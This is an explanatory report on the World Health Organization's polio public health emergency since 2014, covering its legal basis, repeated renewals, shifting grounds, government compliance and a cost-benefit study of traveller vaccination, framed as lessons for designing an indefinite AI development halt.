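# The polio emergency since 2014 and its lessons for an indefinite AI halt

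## What is the polio emergency and why was it declared?

The polio emergency is a formal international alert about the spread of poliovirus from one country to another. Margaret Chan, then Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO), declared it on 5 May 2014. In legal terms it is a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), a status that exists under the International Health Regulations (IHR), a treaty binding 196 countries. It has never lapsed. WHO's Director-General extended the advice attached to it yet again in May 2026, according to the Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *Public Health Emergency status* page, and the expert committee on polio held its 46th meeting on 30 September 2026. (The Initiative, GPEI for short, is the partnership of WHO, UNICEF, Rotary and others that has run the eradication campaign since 1988.)

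WHO's *Emergencies* (2019), a public guide to the rules, describes a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) as a situation that is "serious, sudden, unusual or unexpected". Polio has held this status for more than twelve years, which is oddly long for an emergency, and officials keep renewing it with no foreseeable end.

People who design halts to AI development have reason to care about the effects of such a long emergency. Under a conditional AI halt, governments would agree to stop specified AI training or research if a defined danger sign appeared. Once triggered, the halt might have to continue with no known end date, and it would depend on governments still paying attention and complying years after the first alarm. The worry is emergency fatigue, a loss of attention or compliance caused by the length or repetition of the alarm itself rather than by other events. Polio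 is one place to look for it because the emergency has lasted since 2014 and has produced a written record every few months.

### How polio spreads

Polio mainly affects children under five. According to WHO's *Poliomyelitis (polio)* page, the virus passes from person to person, mostly by the faecal-oral route and less often through contaminated water or food. It multiplies in the intestine and can then invade the nervous system and cause paralysis.

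About 70% of people infected with poliovirus have no symptoms, and about 25% have mild ones such as fever, headache and a sore throat, according to the *Factsheet about poliomyelitis* from the ECDC, the European Union's disease control agency. Fewer than 1% of infections end in irreversible paralysis. For type 1 virus, the kind at issue in 2014, about one in 200 do.

Health workers find polio mainly by looking for paralysed children, so the official case count includes only a small fraction of infections. WHO counted 417 cases in 2013. At one paralysis per 200 infections, that implies more than 80,000 infections, and the true number was probably higher because vaccinated people can catch and spread the virus with little risk of paralysis. Wassilak, Mohamed and Bigouette (2025), in *Impediments to Progress Toward Polio Eradication During 2014–2024*, therefore warn against treating case counts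 as the best measure of progress. Laboratories also test sewage, which can contain virus from people who never fall ill.

In Israel, wild poliovirus circulated for about a year without paralysing anyone. Bruce Aylward, the WHO official in charge of polio, described the episode to reporters on the day of the declaration, in WHO's *Polio Presser* (2014). Israeli laboratories found the virus, which was of Pakistani origin, in sewage in May 2013, and older samples suggested that it had been in the country since February. Vaccination coverage was high, but mainly with the injected, inactivated vaccine (IPV), which protects the nervous system but does little to stop the virus from growing in the gut. To clear the virus, Israel had to bring back the oral vaccine (OPV), a live but weakened virus that builds immunity in the gut.

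Investigators could tell that the Israeli virus came from Pakistan because poliovirus mutates at a steady rate. Laboratories sequence a stretch of about 900 nucleotides that codes for one of the virus's surface proteins. About ten of those nucleotides, or roughly 1.1%, change each year, according to Wassilak and colleagues. Two samples that differ by only a few nucleotides share a recent ancestor, so a laboratory can work out where a virus came from and roughly when it left, which is the basis for saying that one country "exported" polio to another.

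Where too few people are immune, the weakened virus in the oral vaccine can keep spreading between people, and over many months it can regain the ability to paralyse. It is then called circulating vaccine-derived poliovirus (cVDPV), of which type 2 is the most common. Wild poliovirus descends from strains that never went through a vaccine. Of its three types, only type 1 (WPV1) still circulates. Laboratories last detected type 2 in 1999 and type 3 in 2012. Chan's 2014 declaration covered only wild virus, and the committee began to cover vaccine-derived virus the following year.

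### What makes an event an emergency, and who decides

Article 1 of the IHR, in the amended text that accompanies WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), contains the definition. The wording of the criteria is the same as it was in 2014. A PHEIC is an event that

- is extraordinary,
- constitutes a public health risk to other states through the international spread of disease, and
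- potentially requires a coordinated international response.

An event has to meet all three criteria. The legal definition doesn't mention suddenness or set a maximum duration. The word "sudden" comes from WHO's later guide, which lists it as one of several alternatives. The length of the polio emergency therefore fits poorly with the ordinary meaning of "emergency" and with WHO's public explanation of the status, but it doesn't violate the legal definition.

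Affected states, an Emergency Committee and the WHO Director-General all have a part in the decision. A state that finds a possible PHEIC on its territory must notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing it, and must keep supplying information afterwards. The Emergency Committee, a group of outside experts whom the Director-General picks from a standing roster, gives its views on whether the event is a PHEIC, whether an existing one should end, and what advice states should receive. At least one member should be an expert nominated by an affected state. Affected states may also put their case to the committee, but may not delay its meeting to do so. The Director-General then decides, and must consider the committee's advice, the states' own information, the scientific evidence, and the risk of interfering with travel and trade.

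A declaration allows the Director-General to issue temporary recommendations, which are non-binding advice to states on measures such as vaccinating travellers. They expire after three months, but the Director-General can extend them by up to three months at a time.

### From near-eradication to alarm

Polio cases fell by more than 99% between 1988, when the eradication campaign began and there were about 350,000 cases a year, and 2013. Wild virus was endemic in 20 countries in 2000 but in only three by 2014: Afghanistan, Nigeria and Pakistan. India, which many had thought would be the hardest place to eradicate polio, had its last case in 2011. From January 2012 until early 2013 the virus almost stopped crossing borders, and Wassilak and colleagues recall that eradication then seemed "on the threshold".

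Then the virus began to spread over long distances again. Virus from Nigeria reached Somalia and spread from there to Ethiopia and Kenya. Virus from Pakistan reached Syria and then Iraq. It also reached Egypt, Israel, the West Bank and Gaza, where it was found only in sewage. A Nigerian strain spread through Cameroon to Equatorial Guinea, and a single sewage sample in Brazil later contained virus from Equatorial Guinea. By the end of 2013, international spread accounted for 60% of the world's cases. Evidence was also growing that adult travellers were helping to spread the virus, which mattered because vaccination campaigns were aimed at small children.

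About a year and a half before the declaration, the Independent Monitoring Board, a panel that reviews the eradication campaign, had recommended vaccination checks on people leaving Pakistan (Shah, 2012).

The deciding factor was the timing of polio's international spread. Transmission normally drops in the low season, from about January to April, but in those months of 2014 the virus crossed three borders in three separate regions: from Pakistan to Afghanistan, from Syria to Iraq, and from Cameroon to Equatorial Guinea. Chan called an Emergency Committee, which met by teleconference on 28 and 29 April. Its 14 members included one from each of the three endemic countries, and Helen Rees of the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg chaired it. Ten countries had active transmission at the time, and all except Iraq told the committee what they were doing.

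The members agreed unanimously that the situation met the conditions for a PHEIC. Their reasoning, which WHO (2014) published on 5 May, matches the three criteria fairly closely. The spread was extraordinary because it came in the low season, after international spread had nearly ceased. It put other states at risk because many polio-free countries were in conflict, had badly weakened routine vaccination, and would struggle to contain the virus if it came back. It called for coordination because much of the spread ran across land borders, where one state acting alone might achieve less. Rees added at the press conference that a couple of countries had already begun to set their own vaccination rules for travellers, and that the committee preferred a single approach.

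A fear of losing the campaign's gains lay behind all three. The committee warned that the world could fail to eradicate polio if the spread went unchecked, and the high season for transmission was due to begin within weeks. Aylward told reporters that the disease could become endemic again in countries that had got rid of it, and eventually in the whole world.

This was a small event by the usual measures of an epidemic. WHO knew of 74 cases so far that year, 59 of them in Pakistan, and 40 of those in a single district of the tribal areas near the Afghan border. The exported virus that alarmed the committee had caused one known case in Iraq and three in Equatorial Guinea. Cameroon and Syria, two of the three countries that WHO listed as exporters, had reported no new case since January. Aylward said that, apart from Pakistan and the low-season spread, the eradication programme was "in an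 extremely good position". The only earlier PHEIC had been the H1N1 influenza pandemic of 2009, and the next was the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, three months later (Soghaier, Saeed and Zaman, 2015, *Public Health Emergency of International Concern (PHEIC) has Declared Twice in 2014*). Both of those outbreaks were growing fast, whereas polio was close to disappearing when the experts raised the alarm.

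A Reuters reporter asked Aylward whether it was excessive to require a vaccination certificate from everyone leaving Pakistan, when the country's only recent export of the virus seemed to be to Afghanistan, across a notoriously porous border. Aylward answered that most of the newly reinfected places traced their virus back to Pakistan within the previous 12 to 18 months, and that Pakistani virus had also caused an outbreak in China a few years earlier. His answer is convincing about the risk. Because so many infections are silent, a handful of paralysed children can mean thousands of carriers, and three months without a case in Cameroon or Syria was weak evidence that the virus had gone. His answer is less convincing as a defence of certificates, since checking them at an airport does nothing about people who walk across a mountain border. Infection Control Today's *WHO Issues Statement on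 the International Spread of Wild Poliovirus* (2014) records that Equatorial Guinea had joined the list of exporting states by the time the committee met again on 31 July, which partly bore out the concern about silent spread.

Under the committee's reasoning, the campaign had more to lose from a setback as fewer cases remained. Falling case numbers therefore did not by themselves weaken the case for an emergency, although they make most emergencies look less urgent.

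### What the declaration was for

The immediate aim was to stop exports of the virus before the high season. Chan asked the exporting states to make sure that residents and long-term visitors had a recent dose of vaccine before they travelled abroad, and asked the other infected states to encourage the same. But the committee said the overriding priority was to stop transmission inside the infected countries through vaccination campaigns that reached every area.

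A treaty body in Geneva cannot run those campaigns, so Chan first asked the heads of state or government of all ten infected countries to declare stopping polio a national public health emergency. Aylward said the purpose was to mobilise every sector of government so that vaccinators could reach all children, wherever they lived. When asked whether the declaration might give governments more legitimacy to enter conflict areas by force, he replied that WHO would never promote force and that the campaigns needed more money, staff and negotiation with local people. The Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *To Protect Progress, WHO Declares Polio Spread Public Health Emergency* (2014) presented the recommendations as a signal of international commitment to finishing the job.

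Shakeel, Brown and colleagues (2019) argue in *Achieving the end game* that WHO issued the PHEIC primarily to catalyse political advocacy around polio and to activate the temporary recommendations. In its own statement, WHO based its case on the risk of spread instead. But the two accounts are compatible, and the request to heads of state is hard to explain unless WHO wanted political attention as well as vaccinated travellers. If so, a fair test of the emergency has to consider whether it held governments' attention as well as whether travellers were vaccinated.

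Nobody involved spoke in 2014 of an emergency lasting a decade. Aylward thought the world could still stop transmission in time to certify eradication by 2018, and said only Pakistan was off track for the interim target of stopping transmission by the end of 2014. Rees stressed that the recommendations were temporary. But they expected to need more than three months. An exporting state was to keep its travel measures until it had gone at least six months without a new export, or twelve months if it could not document good vaccination work. The recommendations were valid for three months, so even the quickest exit would take twice that long. Chan cited this mismatch when she asked the committee to meet again in three months. Her statement included criteria for when each country could lift its measures but none for ending the emergency.

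## How has a three-month measure lasted twelve years?

In 2014, Chan declared a PHEIC over polio and issued temporary recommendations. The recommendations expire after three months unless the Director-General extends them, but the PHEIC continues until the Director-General decides that it has ended.

The IHR contain a single test for ending a PHEIC. Under Article 12(5) of the amended text, which WHO sent to governments in 2024, the Director-General ends a PHEIC on finding that the event "no longer meets the relevant definition in Article 1". For polio, that means finding that the virus no longer threatens other states, that a coordinated response could no longer be needed, or that the event is no longer extraordinary. The first two findings are hard to make while any poliovirus still crosses borders, so the Director-General has most room for judgement in deciding whether the event is still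 "extraordinary".

### One renewal, step by step

WHO's *Statement of the Forty-Third Meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2025) documents the renewal of autumn 2025, which went as follows.

1. Affected countries report. The recommendations ask infected states to tell the Director-General regularly what they have done, and Article 49(4) requires him to invite affected states to present their views to the committee. In October 2025 the committee received updates on Benin, Cameroon, Chad, Germany, Israel and Pakistan, and detailed written ones on Afghanistan.
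2. The committee meets. Under Article 49, the Director-General calls the meeting, chooses the experts, and sends them an agenda and any recommendations he proposes to issue. Eight of the nine members joined by video on 1 October.
3. The committee advises, as Article 48 provides. The members agreed unanimously that polio was still a PHEIC and advised another three months.
4. The Director-General decides. Article 49(5) makes his decision final. Article 17 tells him to consider whether less restrictive or less intrusive measures would protect health equally well. Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, Chan's successor, accepted the advice on 10 November, 40 days after the meeting.
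5. WHO publishes. Article 49(6) requires the Director-General to send all states the decision, the evidence and the committee's views, and afterwards to make the recommendations public. It sets no deadline. The statement came out on 11 November, according to TravelHealthPro's *Polio*, a page on a British travel-health site.
6. The recommendations expire. Under Article 15(3) this happens automatically after three months, unless the Director-General extends them again.

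The Director-General has most of the power, since he picks the experts, sets their agenda, drafts the recommendations and makes the decision. Affected states' one formal way to push for an end to the emergency is Article 49(7), which lets them propose it and argue for it before the committee.

Article 15(3) also says that temporary recommendations cannot continue past the second World Health Assembly after the declaration of an emergency. The Assembly, WHO's governing body, meets every May, and the second one after Chan's declaration met in 2015. Read literally, the clause should have ended the polio recommendations then.

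The wording of recent renewals suggests one way round the limit, though it relies on a strained reading. In November 2025 Tedros extended the advice and also "determined" that polio continued to be a PHEIC. If every such determination restarts the count, the limit never arrives and the clause that sets it has no effect. The clause makes more sense as a push to move lasting risks onto standing recommendations. *Standing Recommendations under the International Health Regulations (2005)*, a commentary from the American Society of International Law, points out that the IHR set no duration for these.

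### How the grounds changed

Chan's declaration concerned wild virus alone. The committee was still considering only wild virus at its sixth meeting, on 4 August 2015, according to Infection Control Today (2015), but it added vaccine-derived virus at its next meeting, on 10 November. WHO's *Statement on the 8th IHR Emergency Committee meeting*, from early 2016, gives two reasons for concern about vaccine-derived virus: outbreaks exposed serious gaps in immunity in countries otherwise free of polio, and health officials needed to stop the type 2 outbreaks before April 2016, when countries were to withdraw the type 2 oral vaccine simultaneously.

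The new reason for the emergency therefore had a deadline only a few months away. Countries did withdraw the vaccine, but type 2 virus kept circulating. Children born since then get no type 2 virus in their routine oral vaccine, and the injected vaccine does little to protect the gut, so each year's births add to the number of people who can catch and spread type 2. The committee now cites this widening gap in gut immunity as a reason to continue the emergency.

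The response to outbreaks adds to the problem. Since 2021 countries have used a newer type 2 oral vaccine that is much less likely to regain the ability to paralyse. But they have given more than two billion doses, so even a small risk produces some new strains. WHO's *Statement of the forty-fourth meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) attributes 12 of the 13 type 2 strains first detected in 2025 to the newer vaccine.

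Adding vaccine-derived virus also made the emergency larger. In 2014, ten countries had active transmission, all of it wild virus. The October 2025 statement lists 31 different infected countries and territories, and another 14 that WHO was still watching after an earlier infection. Only Afghanistan and Pakistan were listed because of wild virus.

COVID-19 disrupted the eradication campaign from 2020. That June, the committee let some countries report electronically to ease the burden on them, according to WHO's *Statement of the 25th Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2020). WHO's *Statement of the Twenty-Sixth Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2020) records that the October meeting opened with congratulations to everyone who had eliminated wild virus from WHO's African Region. The opening remarks also named COVID-19 and type 2 vaccine-derived virus as growing challenges that the campaign had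 to overcome to "restart progress". Wild virus, the original ground for the emergency, was by then confined to two countries, while the other grounds for extending it were expanding.

The October 2025 statement no longer mentions COVID-19. It cites conflict, weak routine vaccination, displaced populations and tight budgets, with the eradication campaign nearly 30% short of money. A polio programme can work around these conditions but can't end them, and they are likely to outlast any particular outbreak. An emergency based partly on them is therefore likely to last longer than one based only on a few strains of virus.

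The added grounds explain only part of the twelve years. WHO's *Statement of the Thirtieth Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2021) reported that wild virus transmission had fallen to low levels. That was probably the best chance to end the emergency on its 2014 grounds, but vaccine-derived virus prevented it. Wild virus was still endemic in Afghanistan and Pakistan, however, and the two countries together reported 99 cases in 2024. The reasoning in 2014 was that a nearly finished campaign had the most to lose, so low case counts were no reason to stop. A committee that looked only at wild virus could plausibly have renewed the emergency at all 45 of its reviews. The added grounds removed one possible chance to end the emergency early and added conditions for ending it later.

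The latest change came on 19 September 2025, when the amended IHR took effect for 182 of the 196 states parties. The amendments created a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", for diseases that spread widely, threaten to overwhelm health systems and cause serious social or economic disruption. The committee, which first met under the amended rules that October, now has to consider whether polio qualifies, and its members agreed unanimously that it does not. The amendments did not add a new reason for the polio emergency or give it an end date. They broadened the range of poliovirus findings that states must notify to WHO, which may bring more detections before the committee.

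### What became of "extraordinary"

The original case for calling polio's spread extraordinary was that the virus was spreading anew when the world was close to stopping it. The Government of Canada's *World Health Organization Temporary Polio International Health Regulations Recommendations* draws the same contrast. That contrast has weakened with every year of further spread. According to WHO, genetic analysis found at least eight importations of vaccine-derived virus from one country to another in the first nine months of 2025. International spread at that rate is normal for polio in the 2020s.

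The published reasoning has changed accordingly. In 2014 the committee explained why it thought each of the three criteria applied. The October 2025 statement lists many reasons for renewal, nearly all about the risk of further spread or the obstacles to vaccinating children, and the word "extraordinary" does not appear in it. The members presumably still think polio is extraordinary, since they concluded unanimously that it is a PHEIC and a PHEIC must by definition be extraordinary, but readers cannot tell from the statement why they think so.

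One could defend the extensions by arguing that any spread of a disease this close to eradication is extraordinary, even if it happens every year. This argument is reasonable and fits what the committee said in 2014. But it also means that polio will keep meeting the criterion until it is eradicated, so the three-monthly review has very little to decide.

### Each country has a finish line, but the emergency has none

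The recommendations apply country by country, and a country can get off the list by meeting specific conditions. If the latest evidence of infection is a paralysed child, the country must wait 12 months from the onset of paralysis, plus one month for testing and reporting. It must wait longer if laboratories need more time to rule out polio in the other suspected cases from those 12 months and to confirm that sewage samples are free of poliovirus. If the latest evidence is a sewage sample, the country must wait 12 months from the day of collection, plus one month. After either wait, WHO keeps the country on a watch list for another 12 months. The committee can vary these conditions for endemic countries and those with very long outbreaks, which it wants to assess more rigorously.

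Take Germany. Sewage samples collected in Hamburg on 7 and 13 October 2025 contained wild virus related to a strain found in Kandahar, Afghanistan, that August. Later samples were clean. Those two samples from one site put Germany in the same category as Afghanistan and Pakistan. The 13 months ran until 13 November 2026, and a year on the watch list would take Germany to November 2027, assuming that no more wild virus turns up. (Germany has also found vaccine-derived virus, which has its own count.)

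A country in that category can drop its travel measures sooner, after six months without new infections, if it documents high-quality vaccination in every infected and high-risk area. This is stricter than the 2014 condition, which required an exporting state to go six months without a new *export*. A country could have met that condition while the virus was still spreading at home.

The emergency as a whole has no set condition for ending. The October 2025 statement does not give a number of infected countries, or a period without international spread, that would end it. Countries meeting their own conditions won't necessarily end it either, because new countries can join the list as fast as old ones leave. The country conditions also give governments little reason to press for a general end. A government can shed the recommendations by meeting its own 13-month condition, whereas to end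 the emergency under Article 49(7) it would have to persuade the Director-General that polio is no longer an international emergency anywhere.

The nearest thing to an end date is the eradication campaign's own set of targets, which the committee's statements cite at the start, and those have kept moving:

- In January 2023 the aim was to eradicate wild virus and stop type 2 vaccine-derived outbreaks by the end of that year, according to WHO's *Statement of the thirty-fourth Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2023).
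- By July 2024, WHO (2024) was working towards certified eradication of wild virus by 2026 and certified elimination of type 2 vaccine-derived virus by 2028.
- Four months later both dates had slipped by a year, to 2027 and 2029, in WHO's *Statement of the fortieth meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2024).
- In January 2026 the aim was to interrupt wild virus that year and stop the type 2 outbreaks by 2028, with certification to follow at no stated date.

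Some of these targets are for stopping the virus's spread and others are for certification, which comes some time later, so the slippage is smaller than the dates suggest. But the wild-virus goal was less than a year away in January 2023 and still up to a year away in January 2026. Even if the campaign met its targets, the emergency would not end automatically under the IHR.

### Did the recommendations ever lapse?

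An extension takes effect on the date that the Director-General sets, which can be weeks after the committee meets. The extension that followed the October 2025 meeting took effect on 10 November, and the one that followed the meeting of 14 January 2026 took effect on 1 March. On a plain reading of Article 15(3), the recommendations expired after three months, on 10 February, and were out of force for 19 days. WHO called the March decision an extension, although on that reading the recommendations had already expired. The Director-General could have issued new recommendations instead, because the PHEIC itself had continued.

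A longer gap followed. Seven months passed between 1 March and the 46th meeting on 30 September 2026, and in that time the committee met only once, on 14 May, according to WHO's *Statement of the Forty-fifth Meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). Two three-month extensions cover six months at most. The Global Polio Eradication Initiative dates the second to May 2026, in which case it expired by the end of August, about a month before the committee met again. If it took effect later than May, the gap came earlier, after the March extension ended on 1 June.

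These gaps are probably not new. The 46 meetings between April 2014 and September 2026 were 3.3 months apart on average, longer than the three months an extension can last. The decisions that followed the first 45 meetings could cover at most 135 months, but almost 149 months passed between Chan's declaration and the 46th meeting. The recommendations were therefore out of force for more than a year in total, unless Chan and Tedros also extended them between meetings.

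The delay probably did little practical harm, because the recommendations are not binding and governments that already required vaccination certificates had no reason to stop for a few weeks. But the three-month expiry was meant to force a new decision or end the advice, and it seems to have done neither on time.

WHO has also become slower to publish the committee's reasoning, as a sample of meetings shows:

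| Meeting | Held | Statement published | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 28–29 April 2014 | 5 May 2014 | 6 |
| 8th | 12 February 2016 | 1 March 2016 | 18 |
| 26th | 14 October 2020 | 22 October 2020 | 8 |
| 30th | 3 November 2021 | 23 November 2021 | 20 |
| 34th | 25 January 2023 | 2 February 2023 | 8 |
| 39th | 8 July 2024 | 13 August 2024 | 36 |
| 40th | 6 November 2024 | 3 December 2024 | 27 |
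| 43rd | 1 October 2025 | 11 November 2025 | 41 |
| 44th | 14 January 2026 | 4 March 2026 | 49 |
| 45th | 14 May 2026 | 25 August 2026 | 103 |
| 46th | 30 September 2026 | 13 November 2026 | 44 |

In this sample, WHO published its statement within 20 days of each meeting before 2024 and has taken at least 27 days since. The statement on the May 2026 meeting appeared after 103 days, longer than the three months the recommendations can last without an extension.

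The emergency was evidently extended again after the committee's 46th meeting. TravelHealthPro still described polio as a PHEIC after WHO published the meeting's statement on 13 November 2026. It also reported that 21 countries and territories had changed status, which would hardly matter if the recommendations had ended. If the new three-month extension took effect by then, it will expire by mid-February 2027.

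## What were governments asked to do, and did they do it?

WHO's advice to a government depends on the kind of poliovirus in the country. In the first years it also depended on whether the country was exporting the virus. The version that WHO published after the committee's February 2016 meeting, when only Pakistan and Afghanistan counted as exporters, had three levels:

| | Exporting poliovirus | Infected but not exporting | No longer infected but vulnerable |
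|---|---|---|---|
| National emergency | Declare one, at the level of head of state or government | Same | No request |
| Vaccination before travel | Make sure that residents and long-term visitors of all ages have a dose | Encourage a dose | Reach refugees and people who move across borders |
| Proof | International vaccination certificate | Any appropriate document | No request |
| Departure | Stop residents who lack proof | No request | No request |
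| Reports to WHO | Monthly, with counts of travellers vaccinated and stopped | After 12 months without transmission | After 12 months without new virus |

Travellers should get the dose between four weeks and twelve months before the trip, because people usually reach their full immune response within four weeks and immunity in the gut can fade within twelve months, according to *Key Messages regarding the IHR Temporary Recommendations to reduce the international spread* (2016). Someone who has to leave at short notice can get a dose on the day of travel. A resident stopped for lack of proof need not miss the flight, because a vaccinator at the airport can give the drops and sign the certificate.

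In November 2014 Chan added to the original advice by asking Pakistan alone to stop people at departure, according to the WHO statement reprinted in the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *POLIO* bulletin of 22 November 2014. Pakistan had reported 246 cases so far that year, compared with 63 at the same point in 2013. By August 2015 the measure also covered Afghanistan.

By June 2020 WHO had changed its classes so that the strict travel measures applied to any country with wild virus, or with the rarer type 1 or type 3 vaccine-derived virus, whether or not it was exporting the virus. Countries with type 2 vaccine-derived virus only had to encourage vaccination, although type 2 caused 1,009 known cases in 2020, compared with 140 from wild virus. WHO's *Statement of the Twenty-Seventh Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2021) lists five countries in the strict class and 28 with type 2, so most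 infected countries have had mild advice on travellers.

The milder treatment of type 2 has a medical reason. Duintjer Tebbens and Thompson (2017) point out in *Modeling the costs and benefits of temporary recommendations for poliovirus exporting countries* that a traveller who takes live type 2 vaccine can carry that virus into another country and start a new outbreak there. The injected vaccine avoids this risk, but it costs more and mainly helps people whose guts have already been exposed to live type 2 virus.

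### Nobody has the job of checking

According to the commentary from ASIL, the IHR make the recommendations non-binding, provide no mechanism for monitoring whether governments follow them, and do not give WHO's staff that task. WHO's annual report on the treaty gives combined figures, broken down by region at most, so it doesn't show what a particular country did.

*Key Messages* states the obligation more strongly. It says that the advice comes from an agreed procedure under a binding treaty, and that all member states expect infected states to follow it in full. But a government that doesn't follow the advice faces no penalty under the IHR.

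The committee partly filled the gap by asking governments to report on themselves, and it complained in public when the reports fell short. It made one threat, in November 2014, when it told Pakistan that it would consider further steps, such as screening Pakistani travellers when they arrived in other countries, if Pakistan could not fully carry out the travel measures by the next meeting. The committee had not followed through by February 2016, when WHO's advice still did not ask polio-free countries to screen arrivals.

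### How Pakistan began

Pakistan had little time to prepare. *Fake vaccination* (Mandhro and Wasif, 2014) reported that within five days of Chan's declaration, hospital workers in Islamabad and Karachi were handing out vaccination certificates, in some cases without giving the drops. On 13 May the government and WHO announced that every traveller leaving the country would need a certificate from 1 June. In *Polio-related travel restrictions* (Wasif, 2014), an official said the government still had to find vaccine, certificates and staff for every airport, dry port, border exit and hospital involved. Until the forms were printed, health officials could stamp plain paper. Islamabad's airport did not yet have a vaccination booth.

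Pakistan's government sent more than a million vaccination certificates to the provinces and set up vaccination centres at all international airports, officials told The Express Tribune. But enforcement was weak. In 2014, the newspaper Dawn described how airport staff caught a man with a forged certificate, vaccinated him, gave him a real card, noted where the photocopier was and let him fly. An airport official told the paper that other passengers had also used fakes, and that staff had no authority to stop people who had no card at all.

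Pakistani officials knew that other governments were watching. One official letter, quoted by Dawn, warned that lax or inconsistent enforcement could bring "even more stiff measures and a possible travel ban". After the committee's November warning, health minister Saira Afzal Tarar denied that Pakistan faced new travel restrictions and said that provincial governments were vaccinating all passengers. An official in her ministry told Dawn that the government took international advice on polio "very lightly". His example was its refusal to move the polio programme to the disaster agency, so his remark is only indirect evidence about the airport checks.

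It is harder to tell whether governments met the request to declare a national emergency. According to *Key Messages*, infected countries declared emergencies under their heads of state, but Infection Control Today reported that in July 2014 the committee still wanted more effort to declare emergencies or put them into practice. Pakistan shows why putting them into practice matters. Shahnaz Wazir Ali, who coordinated polio work in Sindh province, told Dawn that Pakistan had declared a polio emergency around mid-2012 but that a caretaker prime minister had later shut the programme down. By contrast, a New York Times report in the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *POLIO* bulletin of 7 March 2015 said that police in Khyber-Pakhtunkhwa, where Pakistan's polio crisis was severe, issued hundreds of arrest warrants in early 2015 for parents who refused the vaccine.

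### What the early record shows

The committee's assessments in the first two years were critical but became more favourable. In July 2014 it found that all four exporting countries had started on the travel measures but none had finished. In February 2015 it called implementation "incomplete in all affected countries". That August, according to Infection Control Today, it praised strong progress but complained that Afghanistan was not tracking the vaccination of air travellers or screening them at its international airports. By February 2016 Kabul's airport was following the advice for travellers of all ages.

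Duintjer Tebbens and Thompson collected the figures that governments gave WHO for this period. WHO had given five countries with wild virus the strict advice between May 2014 and the end of 2016. Pakistan, Afghanistan and Cameroon supplied evidence of substantive implementation, while Equatorial Guinea and Syria, then in a civil war, did not. The three countries reported these vaccinations of travellers:

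| Country | Months under the advice | At health facilities | At airports, ports and borders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | 32 | 13,633,910 | 1,154,513 |
| Afghanistan | 20 | 1,672,721 (range 0 to 3,345,443) | 301,411 |
| Cameroon | 11 | 0 | 42,507 |

Pakistan recorded about 460,000 vaccinations a month, which is a serious effort. Health facilities gave more than nine in ten of them, so most recorded travellers got their dose before they reached the airport or border.

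The figures have large gaps, however. Two sources for Afghanistan's health facilities disagreed so much that Duintjer Tebbens and Thompson used the midpoint between zero and 3.3 million. The Pakistani count may be too high, because some staff in the health system that supplied it had signed certificates without giving drops. Nobody published the number of people who left each country, so the 14.8 million vaccinations could have covered nearly all of Pakistan's travellers or only some.

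Compliance was weakest at the land border between Pakistan and Afghanistan, where it mattered most. The advice covered travellers of all ages by road, air and sea, but in early 2016 vaccinators there were immunizing only children under ten. Every export of wild virus from Pakistan that the committee recorded between its July 2014 and February 2016 meetings went to Afghanistan. Exporting countries had told the committee that long borders with heavy traffic made the measures hard to carry out. So governments did more at airports, where passengers already show documents, than on the land route the virus was known to be taking.

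### How other countries gave the advice force

Countries that require vaccination for a visa can enforce it on travellers who would ignore World Health Organization advice. According to the Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *Polio vaccination requirements at borders help to stop polio in its tracks* (2014), China, India and Australia introduced such requirements within months of the declaration. Saudi Arabia had required proof of vaccination from pilgrims from infected countries since 2006. India's rules were the most extensive and also covered Indian residents travelling to certain infected countries.

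Other countries later adopted similar rules. Egypt began requiring polio vaccination certificates from travellers from Pakistan, Afghanistan, Malawi, Mozambique and Congo, according to The News International's *Polio certificate made mandatory for Pakistani passengers travelling to Egypt*. Some countries' rules are less strict than they appear. India vaccinates travellers subject to its rule who arrive without proof of vaccination, and Georgia offers such travellers the oral vaccine at the border, according to International SOS's *Polio Vaccination Entry and Exit Requirements for Travellers*.

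These rules went beyond the advice of WHO, which had asked nothing of polio-free countries. The IHR allow states to add their own measures, as many did in the Ebola emergency that began in August 2014. By February 2016 the committee was urging countries with embassies in Pakistan and Afghanistan to require proof of vaccination with visa applications. In effect, it had come to rely on the separate national rules it had hoped to avoid in 2014.

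Visa rules probably did more for compliance than anything in the IHR, because they gave each traveller a personal reason to comply and needed no cooperation from the government of the country exporting the virus. But a traveller can satisfy them with a forged certificate if nobody detects the forgery, and they hardly affect people who cross a mountain border on foot.

### Did vaccinating travellers pay off?

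By February 2016 the committee had asked WHO's staff at least twice to analyse the costs and benefits of vaccinating every traveller from exporting countries. Duintjer Tebbens and Thompson published an estimate in 2017. They simulated what might have happened without the recommendations, based on the record from 2004 to 2013, when polio-free countries had about one outbreak from imported wild virus for every 140 cases reported worldwide.

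1. For each month of 2014 to 2016, they divided the number of wild cases in the three complying countries by 140. This gave the expected number of new outbreaks abroad. They then drew an actual number at random from a Poisson distribution, the usual model for rare independent events.
2. For each outbreak, they picked one of the 58 real outbreaks of 2004 to 2013 at random and copied its case numbers and the vaccine doses used to stop it.
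3. The cases in that outbreak could start further outbreaks at the same rate, after a delay of about six months. This continued until no cases remained or the simulation reached the end of 2023.
4. They added up the costs of the outbreaks and subtracted the cost of vaccinating travellers.

At that rate, Pakistan's 306 cases in 2014 would lead to about two outbreaks abroad, on average. Most outbreaks stay small, but a few grow and start others.

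Across 1,000 runs, the average saving from avoided outbreaks was $230 million and the average direct cost of vaccinating travellers was $21 million, so the expected net benefit was about $210 million. The recommendations saved more than they cost in 77% of runs, but the gain exceeded $100 million in only 41%. Rare disasters raised the average. One run had 69 outbreaks, and the costliest came to $4.5 billion.

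Duintjer Tebbens and Thompson compared simulated outbreaks in a world without the recommendations with the actual record, in which virus from the three countries caused no outbreak in any polio-free country. This comparison is flawed because, by subtracting one from the other, they credited the recommendations with preventing every simulated outbreak. They acknowledge that nobody can know whether outbreaks would have occurred otherwise. Wild virus had become rarer, and polio-free countries may have improved their own immunity. The simulation also produced no outbreaks in 7.5% of runs, so the clean record could have been luck.

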